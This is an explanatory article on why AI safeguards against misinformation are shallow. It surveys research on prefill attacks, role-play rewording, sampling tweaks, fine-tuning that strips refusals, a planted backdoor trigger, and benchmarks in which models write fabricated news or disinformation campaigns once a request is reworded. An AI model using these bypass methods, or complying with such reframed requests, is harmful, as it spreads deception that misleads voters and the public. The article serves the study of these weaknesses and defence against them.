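# Why AI safeguards against misinformation are shallow, and what stronger ones would require

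## What the safeguards are and where they act

AI safeguards against misinformation are measures meant to keep chatbots, image generators and similar tools from producing or passing on false or misleading content. Some act inside the AI model, through training that makes it decline certain requests. Others act around it, such as filters that screen requests and answers, or staff who investigate suspicious accounts. Roughly one in ten Americans uses chatbots for news, and six in ten say they read AI-written summaries of search results, according to *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a report on election information from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation.

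Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. Disinformation is misinformation that somebody makes or spreads in order to deceive. Digital Watch's *Navigating disinformation* notes, however, that the field has no agreed definitions. The OECD also ties disinformation to falsehoods "knowingly and intentionally created and shared", but an OECD report quoted in RTÉ's *Disinformation issues* defines misinformation more narrowly, as false information "shared unknowingly". The broader definition of misinformation is more useful for AI tools, because a false paragraph that a chatbot gives a voter by mistake becomes disinformation if a campaign knowingly posts it.

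That example contains two different failures. A tool can write a falsehood because a user asked for one, or it can repeat a falsehood to a user who wanted the truth. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), an update to a survey backed by some 30 countries, calls the first kind of failure misuse and the second malfunction. Refusal can remedy only misuse. A chatbot has no reason to refuse a voter who asks when the polls close. If it answers wrongly, the cause lies elsewhere, for instance in what ISD calls data voids, which are topics with so few reliable sources that hostile actors can fill the gap.

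### From text predictor to chatbot

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model takes in all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Because of the randomness, the same request can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. No step checks the text against the facts unless the developer has added something like a web search.

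The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages in which developers build such a model. Pre-training on a vast body of text produces a base model, which has learned little beyond continuing text. Asked for a false news story, it may write the story, or it may list similar requests if the text would probably continue that way. Developers then train the base model to imitate examples of good answers to requests (supervised fine-tuning). In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

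Safety training uses the same two tools. Its examples include harmful requests paired with refusals, and raters favour answers that decline them. The method depends on human raters, and Bengio and colleagues point out that their feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete.

Safety training makes a model more likely to refuse a request for misinformation but leaves it able to write it. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes tests of whether the company's Claude models could plan and run a political influence campaign on their own. With training and safeguards in place, the newest models refused nearly every task. When Anthropic removed the safeguards to measure raw ability, two of them, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, completed more than half. Protection therefore depends heavily on how firmly the refusal holds. Princeton Engineering's *Why it’s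 so easy to jailbreak AI chatbots* describes research that found the refusal concentrated in the first few tokens of an answer, which the researchers called shallow safety alignment.

The model is also only one part of the product. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. Many safeguards are part of the system, so they do not apply when the model is used elsewhere.

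### One request and the places where it could stop

Suppose a user asks a chatbot for a news story reporting that a candidate took a bribe. No bribe took place.

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version in force since November 20, 2026, forbid deceit, impersonation, election interference and attempts to get around the company's safeguards. The line is harder to draw for material that is merely partisan. Under OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions*, a user may get help drafting a speech that a person will deliver, but may not produce campaign messages at scale or fake endorsements or testimonials. Much the same attack on an opponent can therefore be allowed or forbidden depending on how it is used afterward. A policy sets the standard for the training and the filters and gives the company grounds for closing an account, but it doesn't stop anyone by itself.

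Next the request may pass through a classifier, a separate model that flags or blocks text it scores as harmful. Classifiers work from a list of categories that often omits misinformation. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a filter for outside developers with 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm and violence, but none for false content. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists 14 categories for Llama Guard, including defamation and elections. According to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*, the elections category covers factual errors about electoral systems and processes, such as the time or place of voting. A made-up story about a candidate taking a bribe falls outside that category, though the defamation category might catch it. The large companies also run their own classifiers, including some at Anthropic that check for breaches of its election rules. Even with the right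 category, a classifier has trouble identifying misinformation, because a request for a story about a candidate's bribe can read the same whether or not the candidate took one.

If the request gets through, the model itself may refuse. Unlike a filter that receives a single message, it can use the whole conversation, the developer's standing instructions, and whatever its training data contained about the candidate. But it can't verify who is typing or why, and a novelist and a propagandist can send identical words. Developers still report high refusal rates for plain requests. Anthropic tested two models on 300 harmful election requests, which they should decline, and 300 legitimate ones, which they should fulfil. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 100%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.8%, or about one wrong response in 600. The score doesn't show whether Sonnet wrote something it shouldn't have or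 refused a harmless request. In simulated multi-turn conversations that built up an influence operation, the figures fell to 94% and 90%.

A second filter can check the finished answer, which helps when the request hid its purpose, but this check often comes late. Many chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, whereas OpenAI's developer filter returns scores only once the answer is complete. The filter can also flag a refusal for mentioning the harmful thing, so OpenAI advises developers to treat the scores as signals rather than automatic decisions. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, the company typically responds to a detected problem in its own consumer products by showing a warning or blocking the reply. It may also prevent the user from sharing the chat, and it bans accounts only in rare cases.

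Provenance labels let others find out later that AI made a piece of content, but they do not block it. They can be visible marks, hidden watermarks or attached records. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes two kinds for images, a hidden watermark and a signed record in the file. These could mark a picture that accompanied the bribe story, but not the story's text. Text can be watermarked through distinctive word choices, but Bengio and colleagues report that fairly simple processing can remove or forge labels of every sort. Even an intact label does not show whether the content is false.

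The company may still notice the user, because hundreds of false stories from a handful of accounts don't look like a writing exercise the way a single story does. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes software that summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries together to find abuse visible only in aggregate, such as automated influence operations. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* acknowledges that automated systems can miss intent, so human reviewers also look at the surrounding conversation and at behaviour over time. All this happens after at least some of the content is out, and it covers only one company's traffic. Gizmodo's *OpenAI gives us a glimpse of how it monitors for misuse* describes a Russian operation that reportedly used ChatGPT to write video prompts for other companies' models. OpenAI could observe the prompts being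 written, but the videos were generated elsewhere.

The last place a safeguard can act is the social media platform where the user posts the story. Unlike the AI company, the platform has data on the posting account's history, how fast the story spreads, and who shares it. But it doesn't have the original request, and it usually has no direct evidence that a machine wrote the text. OpenAI has offered to work with platforms that want to use provenance marks as one signal in deciding which civic content to recommend.

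Developers call this layering defence-in-depth. Each safeguard is meant to catch what another lets through, which works to the extent that they fail on different requests. They tend to fail together on the bribe story, because most of them check wording, category or behaviour, and hardly any check whether a bribe took place.

Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also have far fewer safeguards. Users can run them without the developer's filters or account monitoring, which leaves only the model's own refusals and the platform's safeguards. Users can also weaken the refusals by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of examples. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 examples were enough to undo techniques designed to make models resist harmful modification. They put open-weight models less than a year behind the best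 closed ones.

### How to read an attack success rate

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training was meant to prevent. It need not be technical. Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu of the University of Technology Sydney found that commercial chatbots that refused a direct request for disinformation complied when the same request was made to look innocent. Researchers usually report such results as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model produces the content it should have withheld. Rates from different studies usually shouldn't be compared, though people often do so.

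One reason is that studies count attempts differently. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a comparison in which Huang and colleagues reported success rates of 89% for their own attack on a Llama 2 model and 31% for an established rival. The rival got one try per request, while the new attack got 392 and was counted as successful if any of them worked. If each try has a 1% chance of working, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues then took 160 harmful requests from another study and put each one to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times, with no jailbreak but with a higher randomness setting. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests; the original study had reported 31% for one try. Both ways of counting are legitimate. The best-of-many rate is the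 better guide to what a determined propagandist can get by repeating a request, while the single-try rate is closer to what happens with a casual request.

The requests also differ, and some are barely harmful. Among those 160 requests, the political activities category had success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly fine to answer. Some responses counted as safeguard failures may therefore be appropriate.

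Then somebody, or more often some program, has to judge each answer. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly counts as successes. The rate a study can expect to report is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

When a model is fairly safe, the harmless answers a judge miscounts as successes can outnumber the real successes it recognises. If the true rate is 2%, and the judge recognises 90% of real successes and miscounts 5% of harmless answers, the measured rate will average 6.7%. The judge's error rates can also vary between models, so two equally safe models can get different scores.

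False news is especially hard for automated judges to score. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) had eight of them score the same answers from two small, older Llama models, so the results are more informative about judges than about current chatbots. On the 520 answers from Llama-3, the attack success rate was 1.9% according to one judge and 7.7% according to another. A human annotator, one of the researchers working alone, put it at 5.0%. The strictest judge missed 16 of the 26 successes the human counted, and 14 of those 16 were answers to requests for misinformation such as fake news or fake reviews. Llama-3 answered one fake-news request with an absurd story about pirates, which two judges flagged for violence and two others passed as parody.

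A filter can flag about the right number of answers and still flag the wrong ones. Across both models, OpenAI's moderation filter flagged 58 answers and the human annotator flagged 48, but the two sets shared only 13 answers. The filter missed most of the fake news, for which it has no category, and the answers that only the filter flagged were mostly refusals that mentioned bombs or other weapons.

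Few studies report enough for readers to spot this. Of the 76 papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 23 did not define harm and only five developed their own definition. A claim that one model is safer than another is most reliable when a single team gave both models the same requests, allowed the same number of tries, and checked the judge's errors on each model separately.

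## How refusal training can end up governing only the first words

A refusal can run to hundreds of tokens, and safety training may change the probability of some far more than others. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) found that it mainly affects the first few, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. The team, from Princeton University and Google DeepMind, released the paper as a preprint in 2024 and won an Outstanding Paper Award in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, according to Princeton Engineering.

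A model has shallow safety alignment if training changed the base model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of an answer, enough to produce a basic refusal. Once such a model gets past those tokens, it continues much as the base model would have.

### A refusal opening does most of the work

Qi and colleagues tested two small open-weight models, Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B, each in a base version and a safety-trained version. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of misuse, and GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful. The safety-trained models' refusals mostly began with the same few words. Llama opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases, and Gemma with "I am unable" in 96.7%.

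The researchers then gave those stock openings to the base models and let them finish the answer. The table shows how often the result was harmful.

| Opening supplied to the base model | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I cannot" | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I cannot fulfill" | 5.4% | 2.7% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

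The trained versions, with no opening supplied, scored 0% and 2.1%, so five words of apology were enough to make an untrained model look about as safe as a trained one. The likely reason is that, in ordinary writing, people who begin by declining to do something seldom go on to do it, and a base model learns that pattern. Safety training therefore only has to make the opening of a refusal likely, because the model already tends to continue refusing once it has begun.

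### Where training changed the model

To check whether Llama and Gemma had in fact learned this shortcut, Qi and colleagues compared each trained model with its own base version on harmful answers. The trained models would not write such answers, so a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote one for each of the 330 instructions. At each point in an answer, the researchers gave both versions the same preceding text and compared their probabilities for the next token.

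Their measure was KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which expresses how far one set of probabilities departs from another. It is zero when the two sets are identical, and it grows as the first set favours outcomes that the second considers unlikely. If x is the instruction and y₁, y₂, … are the tokens of the harmful answer, the divergence at position k is

D(k) = Σ P_aligned(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) × log [ P_aligned(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) / P_base(v | x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ],

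where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. For each possible next token, one takes the logarithm of the ratio between the two models' probabilities, and then averages those logarithms, weighting each by the trained model's probability.

Suppose only two tokens are possible, one that begins a refusal and one that begins a compliant answer. If the base model gives the refusal token a 10% probability and the trained model gives it 99%, the divergence between them (with natural logarithms) is 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.10) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.90), or about 2.2. If the two models give a token 50% and 55% at some later position, the divergence there is about 0.005. For both Llama and Gemma, the measured divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than over the later ones.

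This comparison has two weaknesses. KL divergence measures how much training changed the model's predictions, but not whether the change made the model safer. The trained versions also differ from the base versions by everything the developers did after pre-training, including training them to follow instructions, so the curve doesn't isolate the effect of safety training.

In a more direct, behavioural test, Qi and colleagues supplied the first tokens of a harmful answer to the trained Llama model and let it continue. Its rate of harmful answers rose from near zero with no supplied tokens to 42.1% after five, 51.5% after ten, 56.1% after 20 and 57.0% after 40. Most of the increase came from the first five tokens, which is three or four words. The rate levelled off well short of 100%, but the base model gave harmful answers to only 68.6% of the same instructions with no supplied tokens, so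 a few words undid most of the difference that training had made.

Visitors to a chatbot's website normally can't write the start of its answer, but people running an open-weight model can, and so can outside developers if the company's programming interface allows it. In the 2024 preprint, Qi and colleagues noted that Anthropic then offered this feature for Claude as a way to steer its answers.

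### The arithmetic of a suppressed answer

A language model's probability of producing a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for each successive token. Split the answer after its first token, and the probability of a harmful answer h to a request x becomes

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁).

Say that training has pushed the probability of a compliant first token down to 0.001 and has left the rest alone, so that after such a start a harmful continuation has a probability of 0.9. The harmful answer then has a probability of 0.001 × 0.9 = 0.0009, or fewer than one in a thousand. By any ordinary test the model is safe. But if somebody supplies the first token, the first factor drops out and the probability is 0.9. (Qi and colleagues make the same point with the extreme values 0 and 1.)

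A second model might give the compliant first token a probability of 0.1 and the harmful continuation after it a probability of 0.009. It would also produce the harmful answer with a probability of 0.0009, so a tester who only sends requests and counts harmful answers couldn't tell the two models apart. But when somebody supplies the first token, the second model writes the harmful answer less than 1% of the time. High refusal scores on plain requests are therefore weak evidence of how a model behaves once something has disturbed its opening.

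### Why training settles for the opening

Neither stage of safety training does much to train the model beyond the first words of its response. People who write example refusals for supervised fine-tuning begin them with the refusal. Hardly anyone would write one that starts explaining how to do something harmful and then stops halfway to decline. The model is therefore never trained to recover once it has begun a harmful answer.

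Reinforcement learning could in principle train what a model writes after a compliant opening, because it scores answers the model has generated itself. But as the model learns to open with a refusal, it generates fewer compliant openings, so training has fewer chances to penalise what follows them. Once the probability of a compliant opening falls to 0.001, 10,000 practice answers would include only about ten.

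Later theoretical work reaches much the same conclusion. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) starts from the tendency of text to continue the way it began, which it calls autoregressive consistency. After an opening refusal, the remaining tokens already follow almost automatically. The paper proves that under this condition the gradient (the signal used to adjust the model during training) is small at late positions, whichever training objective the developer chose. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) extends the argument to direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, but attributes the effect to the structure of the task. An early token influences every later prediction, so the parameters behind it receive signals from many parts of the answer, while a late token contributes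 little beyond its own prediction.

The explanations differ, but both imply that a developer can't expect more of the same training to deepen the effect. Neither rules out a deeper effect. *SAVeR²* (2026), for example, describes a training method for reasoning models that keeps the divergence from the base model high well past the first tokens.

### One flaw behind several weaknesses

Before 2024, researchers had found several seemingly unrelated ways around refusals. Qi and colleagues argue that many of them succeed by changing how the answer begins. The simplest is to supply the opening directly. Another uses a computer search to find a string of characters that, when attached to a request, makes a compliant opening likely. The search usually targets only the first few words, which is enough if the model cannot recover after them. On the trained Llama model, these search attacks succeeded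 on 36.5% of the 330 instructions and on 65.6% of requests in a second test set.

An attacker can make a harmful answer more likely without any special text by changing the model's randomness settings. If looser settings raise the chance of a compliant first token from 0.001 to 0.05, the probability of the harmful answer in the example above rises from 0.0009 to 0.045, and enough tries will produce one. Qi and colleagues measured success rates of 54.9% and 84.3% on two test sets when they varied these settings.

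Fine-tuning does more lasting damage because it changes the model itself. The researchers trained the safety-trained Llama on 100 harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two parameter updates, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six. Each update used a batch of up to 64 examples, so the model had gone through the set only a few times by then.

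The speed makes sense given how fine-tuning works. Fine-tuning adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which for each token in an example is −log P, where P is the probability the model gave that token. A compliant first token with a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9, while a later token with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1. The pressure to change therefore falls overwhelmingly on the opening, the only part of the response that safety training had affected. Qi and colleagues observed this pattern in the losses, in the gradients and in how far the fine-tuned model drifted from the original. They also found some causal evidence. When they limited how much fine-tuning could change the model's predictions, mainly for the first five tokens, training on the harmful examples produced an attack success rate of 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the limit.

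Harmless training data can have a similar effect, but much less consistently. Fine-tuning Llama to summarise chat conversations raised its attack success rate from 1.5% to 23.4%. Training it to write database queries raised the rate to 15.4%, and training it on school mathematics raised it to only 3.3%. Gemma's rate never rose above 3% on any of the three tasks. A company that adapts a model to its own business might therefore weaken the refusals without noticing, or might not weaken them at all, and it can't reliably predict which from the task alone. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) notes that the choice of harmless examples also matters.

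Deliberate tampering can be hard to spot. In another experiment, Qi and colleagues used fine-tuning to plant a hidden trigger in Llama. The model then gave harmful answers to 7.6% of requests without the trigger and 90.9% of requests with it, so a safety test that didn't include the trigger would have missed most of the problem.

This explains a lot, but Qi and colleagues say it doesn't explain every weakness, and later work supports them. *Safety Offset Learning* cites a 2026 attack by Kazdan and colleagues in which the fine-tuned model still opens with a refusal but then complies. The attack defeats defences that protect only the first tokens, which it couldn't do if only the opening mattered.

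### Newer models

Llama 2 was released in 2023 and Gemma-7B in early 2024, and both are much smaller than today's leading models. Developers have since had time to learn about the problem, but models released in 2025 mostly failed the same kind of test.

Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, gave models the opening of a harmful answer, ranging from a few dozen tokens to thousands. To produce the longer openings, they used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to train a GPT model that complied with every harmful request in four test sets and wrote more than 3,500 tokens on average. This is also evidence that fine-tuning can remove refusals from a closed commercial model as well as from a small open one. On one of the test sets, models that had refused nearly 100% of plain requests, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, refused fewer than 10% when given 25 tokens of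 a harmful answer. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 was more resistant, but its refusal rate was below 25% with 100 supplied tokens.

These figures count refusals, not harmful answers. The researchers looked for stock refusal phrases in the next 50 tokens, so a model that changed the subject or declined in unusual words would count as failing to refuse. The rate of harmful continuations is probably somewhat lower than the drop in refusals suggests.

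*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* (Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine, 2026), from the non-profit research institute FAR.AI, is the broadest survey. The researchers tested 50 open-weight models from six developers with 23 types of supplied opening. Their main test set had 179 unambiguously harmful requests, mostly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as successful only if two automated judges both rated the answer as seriously harmful. On most of the large recent models, the best single type of opening succeeded on more than 90% of requests, given five tries at each request. With all 23 types available, the success rate came close to 100% for nearly every model.

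That second figure is based on 115 tries per request, which favors the attacker. For a fair comparison, Struppek and colleagues also sent each request 115 times with no opening supplied. DeepSeek-R1 gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of requests, so it was already very vulnerable without a supplied opening. Kimi-K2-Thinking and Qwen3-Next refused far more consistently until an attacker supplied one, so they fit the shallow pattern better.

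Within most model families, the large and small versions were about equally vulnerable, and in one family the larger models did worse. But the results also showed signs of progress. Openings that merely signalled agreement, the kind that had made the weakness famous, succeeded on only about 20% of requests on average across six leading models, while the most effective type averaged 74%. Current models can often recover from a few friendly words but have much more trouble with a carefully designed opening.

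Other research now starts from this finding. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Microsoft Research and the University of California, Davis, assumes that current models' safeguards are shallow and builds a defence on that assumption. Its KL measurements concern models trained for this purpose, so they don't add independent evidence about other models.

### Models that reason before answering

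Many current models write out a chain of reasoning, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before they answer. This ought to help, because a model could detect the harm late in its reasoning and still refuse, so the decision would no longer depend only on the first words of the answer.

Struppek and colleagues found some support for that hope. When they supplied the opening of gpt-oss-120B's reasoning, the attack succeeded on only 25% of requests, even with every type of opening available. The model usually explained briefly why the request was out of bounds and then refused. Qwen3-Next Thinking also did better than most, with attacks succeeding on 75% of requests. But the protection depended on the model doing its own reasoning. When gpt-oss went straight to the answer, attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time, and an opening tailored to its habits of reasoning succeeded 92% of the time.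 Several other reasoning models wrote out the harmful material in their reasoning and then refused in the final answer. Struppek and colleagues counted these cases as successful attacks, which is reasonable for open-weight models because users can read everything the model writes, though a chatbot that hides its reasoning would look safer under the same test.

In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) found that a model's eventual refusal can often be predicted at the start of its reasoning, which calls into question how much the reasoning contributes to the decision. They studied four open-weight models with roughly 8 to 20 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a simple classifier on the hidden state, the long list of numbers the model computes internally at every token, taken at the first token of the reasoning. The classifier predicted whether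 the model would eventually refuse with an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.95, meaning that it correctly ranks a random pair of refused and answered requests 84% to 95% of the time. The first word itself was nearly useless as a predictor, so the information was in the hidden state before it appeared in the text.

Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning off at various points and had the model produce eight final answers from each. The uncertainty of the outcome can be measured by 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of refusals among those answers. It is 1 when half the answers are refusals and 0 when all or none are. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the average was already below 0.2, about the value when 95% of answers agree. Some of the reasoning appeared to swing between refusing and complying, but between 71% and 92% of these swings had no statistically significant effect on the final answer.

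Turning on reasoning changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of requests, and no model got better at both answering harmless requests and refusing harmful ones. Three became more willing to answer both kinds, and the fourth refused more of both. Ri and colleagues concede that an early decision isn't a fault in itself, since some requests are obvious. But the models seldom seem to use the reasoning on less obvious requests.

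Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, attribute a larger role to the reasoning. For each of 1,946 requests, they generated five chains of reasoning and five answers from each chain. Answers from the same chain agreed with each other much more than answers from different chains did, so the outcome can't have been fixed before the reasoning began. In requests where the outcome depended heavily on the chain, the first sentence of reasoning often determined whether a small model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning would refuse, and two first sentences with nearly the same meaning could reliably lead to opposite results. In gpt-oss-20B, the decision developed more gradually.

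The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Ri and colleagues averaged over thousands of requests, most of which have a predictable outcome, while Yamaguchi and colleagues selected requests that could go either way. Both sets of results are also compatible with the outcome being settled in the first fifth of the reasoning. The two models may differ because OpenAI trained gpt-oss to reason about its safety rules, while no such training is documented for the imitator. But they also differ in size and design, and comparing only two models can't separate these causes. For the imitator, at least, the safeguard still seems to be shallow, with the outcome depending on the first words of the reasoning instead of the first words of the answer.

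Neither team tested the largest commercial models. Those models may deliberate more, but the results for Claude Sonnet 4 are a reason not to assume so.

### Explanations from inside the model

A rival line of research looks for the weakness in the model's internal representations more than in the position of tokens. It starts from a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues, summarised by Yamaguchi and colleagues, that refusal in chat models without reasoning depends on a single direction in the hidden state, meaning one particular pattern in the numbers the model computes internally. Removing this pattern disables refusal and leaves the model's other abilities almost intact.

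On this view, refusals are fragile wherever in the answer they occur, because they depend on one narrow mechanism. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) also calls this shallow, but in a different sense. The models it examined could distinguish right from wrong in some detail, yet their refusals depended on only a narrow signal of harm. *HARC* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B represents "this is harmful" and "I should refuse" separately, and that the two diverge most in the later stages of processing. It hypothesizes that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal representation but leave the harm representation in place.

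Some models apparently still register that an answer is harmful even when they fail to refuse. Zhang and colleagues inserted special tokens partway through answers and trained a simple classifier on the hidden states at those tokens. It told harmful answers from harmless ones with more than 99.5% accuracy across many models, including in cases where the model had stopped refusing. The signal also survived fine-tuning that had removed most refusals. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

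Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, place the failure at the opposite end of the process from Ri and colleagues. They trained a classifier to estimate, at each token, how strongly the hidden state pointed towards refusal. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the score stayed high throughout the reasoning, then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. A small number of attention heads, which carry information forward from earlier tokens, caused much of the drop, and disabling about 3% of them reduced attack success rates to below 10%.

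That is hard to reconcile with a simple account based on first words, and also with Yamaguchi and colleagues' finding that one of the same models often reached its decision in its opening sentence. The classifier in the Yin study may detect recognition of harm more than a decision to refuse. If so, the score could stay high in a model that was going to comply all along. The attention-head experiment shows that the heads affect the outcome, but it doesn't establish what the score measures.

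*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes that there is just one refusal direction. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the direction from reasoning models, harmful answers increased, but less reliably than in older chat models, and performance on harmless reasoning tasks typically fell by 5% to 30%. Refusal in these models is more entangled with everything else they do, so it should be harder to remove without damaging other behavior.

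The internal accounts and Qi and colleagues' diagnosis mostly describe the same weakness at different levels. Ri and colleagues found that the signal for refusal surges as the model finishes reading the request, just before it starts writing. The opening words would then be the first visible result of an internal decision, and because every later token builds on them, replacing them can override that decision. The accounts differ on the remedy. The attack by Kazdan and colleagues suggests that protecting the opening isn't enough, though it should be if the opening were the whole problem.

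Both accounts also assume that the model recognises the request as harmful. That assumption is fair for weapons, the subject of most requests in Struppek and colleagues' main test, but much less safe for the made-up bribe story.

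## Why reworded requests for false content are often accepted

In September 2025, Lin Tian and Marian-Andrei Rizoiu described an experiment in an article on the University of Technology Sydney website. They asked a commercial language model to create disinformation about Australian political parties, and it refused. They then presented the same request as a simulation in which the model was a helpful social media marketer working on general strategy. The model wrote a whole campaign that falsely described the Labor Party's policy on superannuation (Australia's retirement savings system) as a kind of inheritance tax. The campaign included posts adapted to each platform, a hashtag plan and ideas for pictures.

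Tian and Rizoiu saw the same pattern in several popular models, but they give no counts. Counts matter because chatbots answer with some randomness. If a model refused a request 80% of the time regardless of wording, trying each wording once would still produce a refusal followed by compliance in 16% of cases (0.8 × 0.2). Chance is unlikely to explain the same result in several models, but the size of the effect remains unknown. The new wording also changed the setting, the model's role and the stated purpose at once, so the test can't show which change mattered.

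### Misjudging the request

Tian and Rizoiu attribute the result to shallow safety alignment, the weakness that Qi and colleagues found in the first few tokens of an answer. They also claim that the model doesn't really know what is harmful or why it should refuse. These are different explanations, and they imply different fixes.

In the Sydney test, only the request was reworded, and the model produced a compliant opening without being given one. This differs from an attack that supplies the start of the answer and leaves the request plainly harmful. In the earlier arithmetic, the probability of a harmful answer was the probability of a compliant first token multiplied by the probability of continuing from there. If rewording raises the first factor from 0.001 to 0.6 and the second stays at 0.9, the probability of a harmful answer rises from 0.0009 to 0.54. Shallow training explains why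 the second factor is high, and so why nothing stops the answer once it has begun, but it doesn't explain why the first factor rose.

Deeper training might not help much here. A model that can abandon a harmful answer halfway still has to detect that the answer is harmful, and a post attacking a pension policy resembles ordinary political copy if the model has no information about the policy. Ri and colleagues also found that a model's hidden state often predicts refusal before the first word of the answer, which suggests that refusal depends heavily on how the model interprets the request.

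In *Jailbroken* (2023), Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt studied early versions of GPT-4 and Claude and proposed two causes of safety failures. The first is competing objectives. Training rewards a model both for following instructions and for refusing harmful ones, and an attacker can write a request that brings these goals into conflict. The second is mismatched generalization. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model may understand a request in a form in which it never learned to refuse. They expected that making models larger wouldn't solve this, since a more capable model understands more of these forms.

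Either cause could explain the Sydney result. Training for helpfulness rewards carrying out tasks like a marketing brief, and such a brief also differs from the blunt requests that people tend to write as examples of what to refuse.

### Removing the words "fake news"

*JailNewsBench* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, March 2026) provides the counts that the Sydney test lacks. The benchmark has about 300,000 instructions in 22 languages, built from real news articles from 34 countries and territories. For each article, GPT-5 picked a plausible motive (financial, political, social or psychological) and wrote an instruction to rewrite the story with fabricated details that contradict the original. One example is an instruction to write an article portraying an Irish rugby team as close to collapse, in order to damage its reputation.

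The researchers gave nine models these instructions in three forms. The first began by explicitly describing the task as writing fake news. The second left out that label, and the third combined the unlabelled instruction with each of five types of jailbreak. The table gives the attack success rates, averaged over all regions.

| Model | Labelled as fake news | Fabrication requested, no label | With a jailbreak |
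| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 10.2% | 51.2% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 12.5% | 49.8% | 77.6% |
| Claude 4 | 11.8% | 47.3% | 76.1% |
| DeepSeek-70B | 13.7% | 64.1% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek-8B | 15.2% | 67.5% | 84.9% |
| Qwen3-30B | 16.9% | 62.9% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.4% | 69.2% | 86.3% |
| Llama3-70B | 18.6% | 60.6% | 78.0% |
| Llama3-8B | 20.3% | 65.8% | 85.2% |

For GPT-5, dropping the label raised the success rate by 41 percentage points, and adding a jailbreak raised it by another 24. In all nine models, dropping the label made more difference than the jailbreak. The unlabelled instruction still tells the model to invent things that contradict the source, and usually explains why. A model that judged requests by their content should therefore refuse the labelled and unlabelled versions about equally often.

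Some of the extra compliance without the "fake news" label may be reasonable, because a made-up story about a troubled rugby team could be fiction or a joke, and the label rules those out. But the malicious motive is there with or without the label, so the label tells a careful reader little, and it's hard to see how it could justify a fivefold difference. The low rates in the first column are also less reassuring than they look, because somebody who wants to deceive the public has no reason to call the result fake news when asking for it.

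The trigger for refusal is probably closer to a direct order to write fake news than to the words "fake news" alone. Safety training most likely presented the problem as a direct order. One of the five jailbreaks mentions fake news but phrases the request as a prohibition, and GPT-5 still answered 74.6% of the time. Some of those answers may only have described what fake news looks like, which would be harmless.

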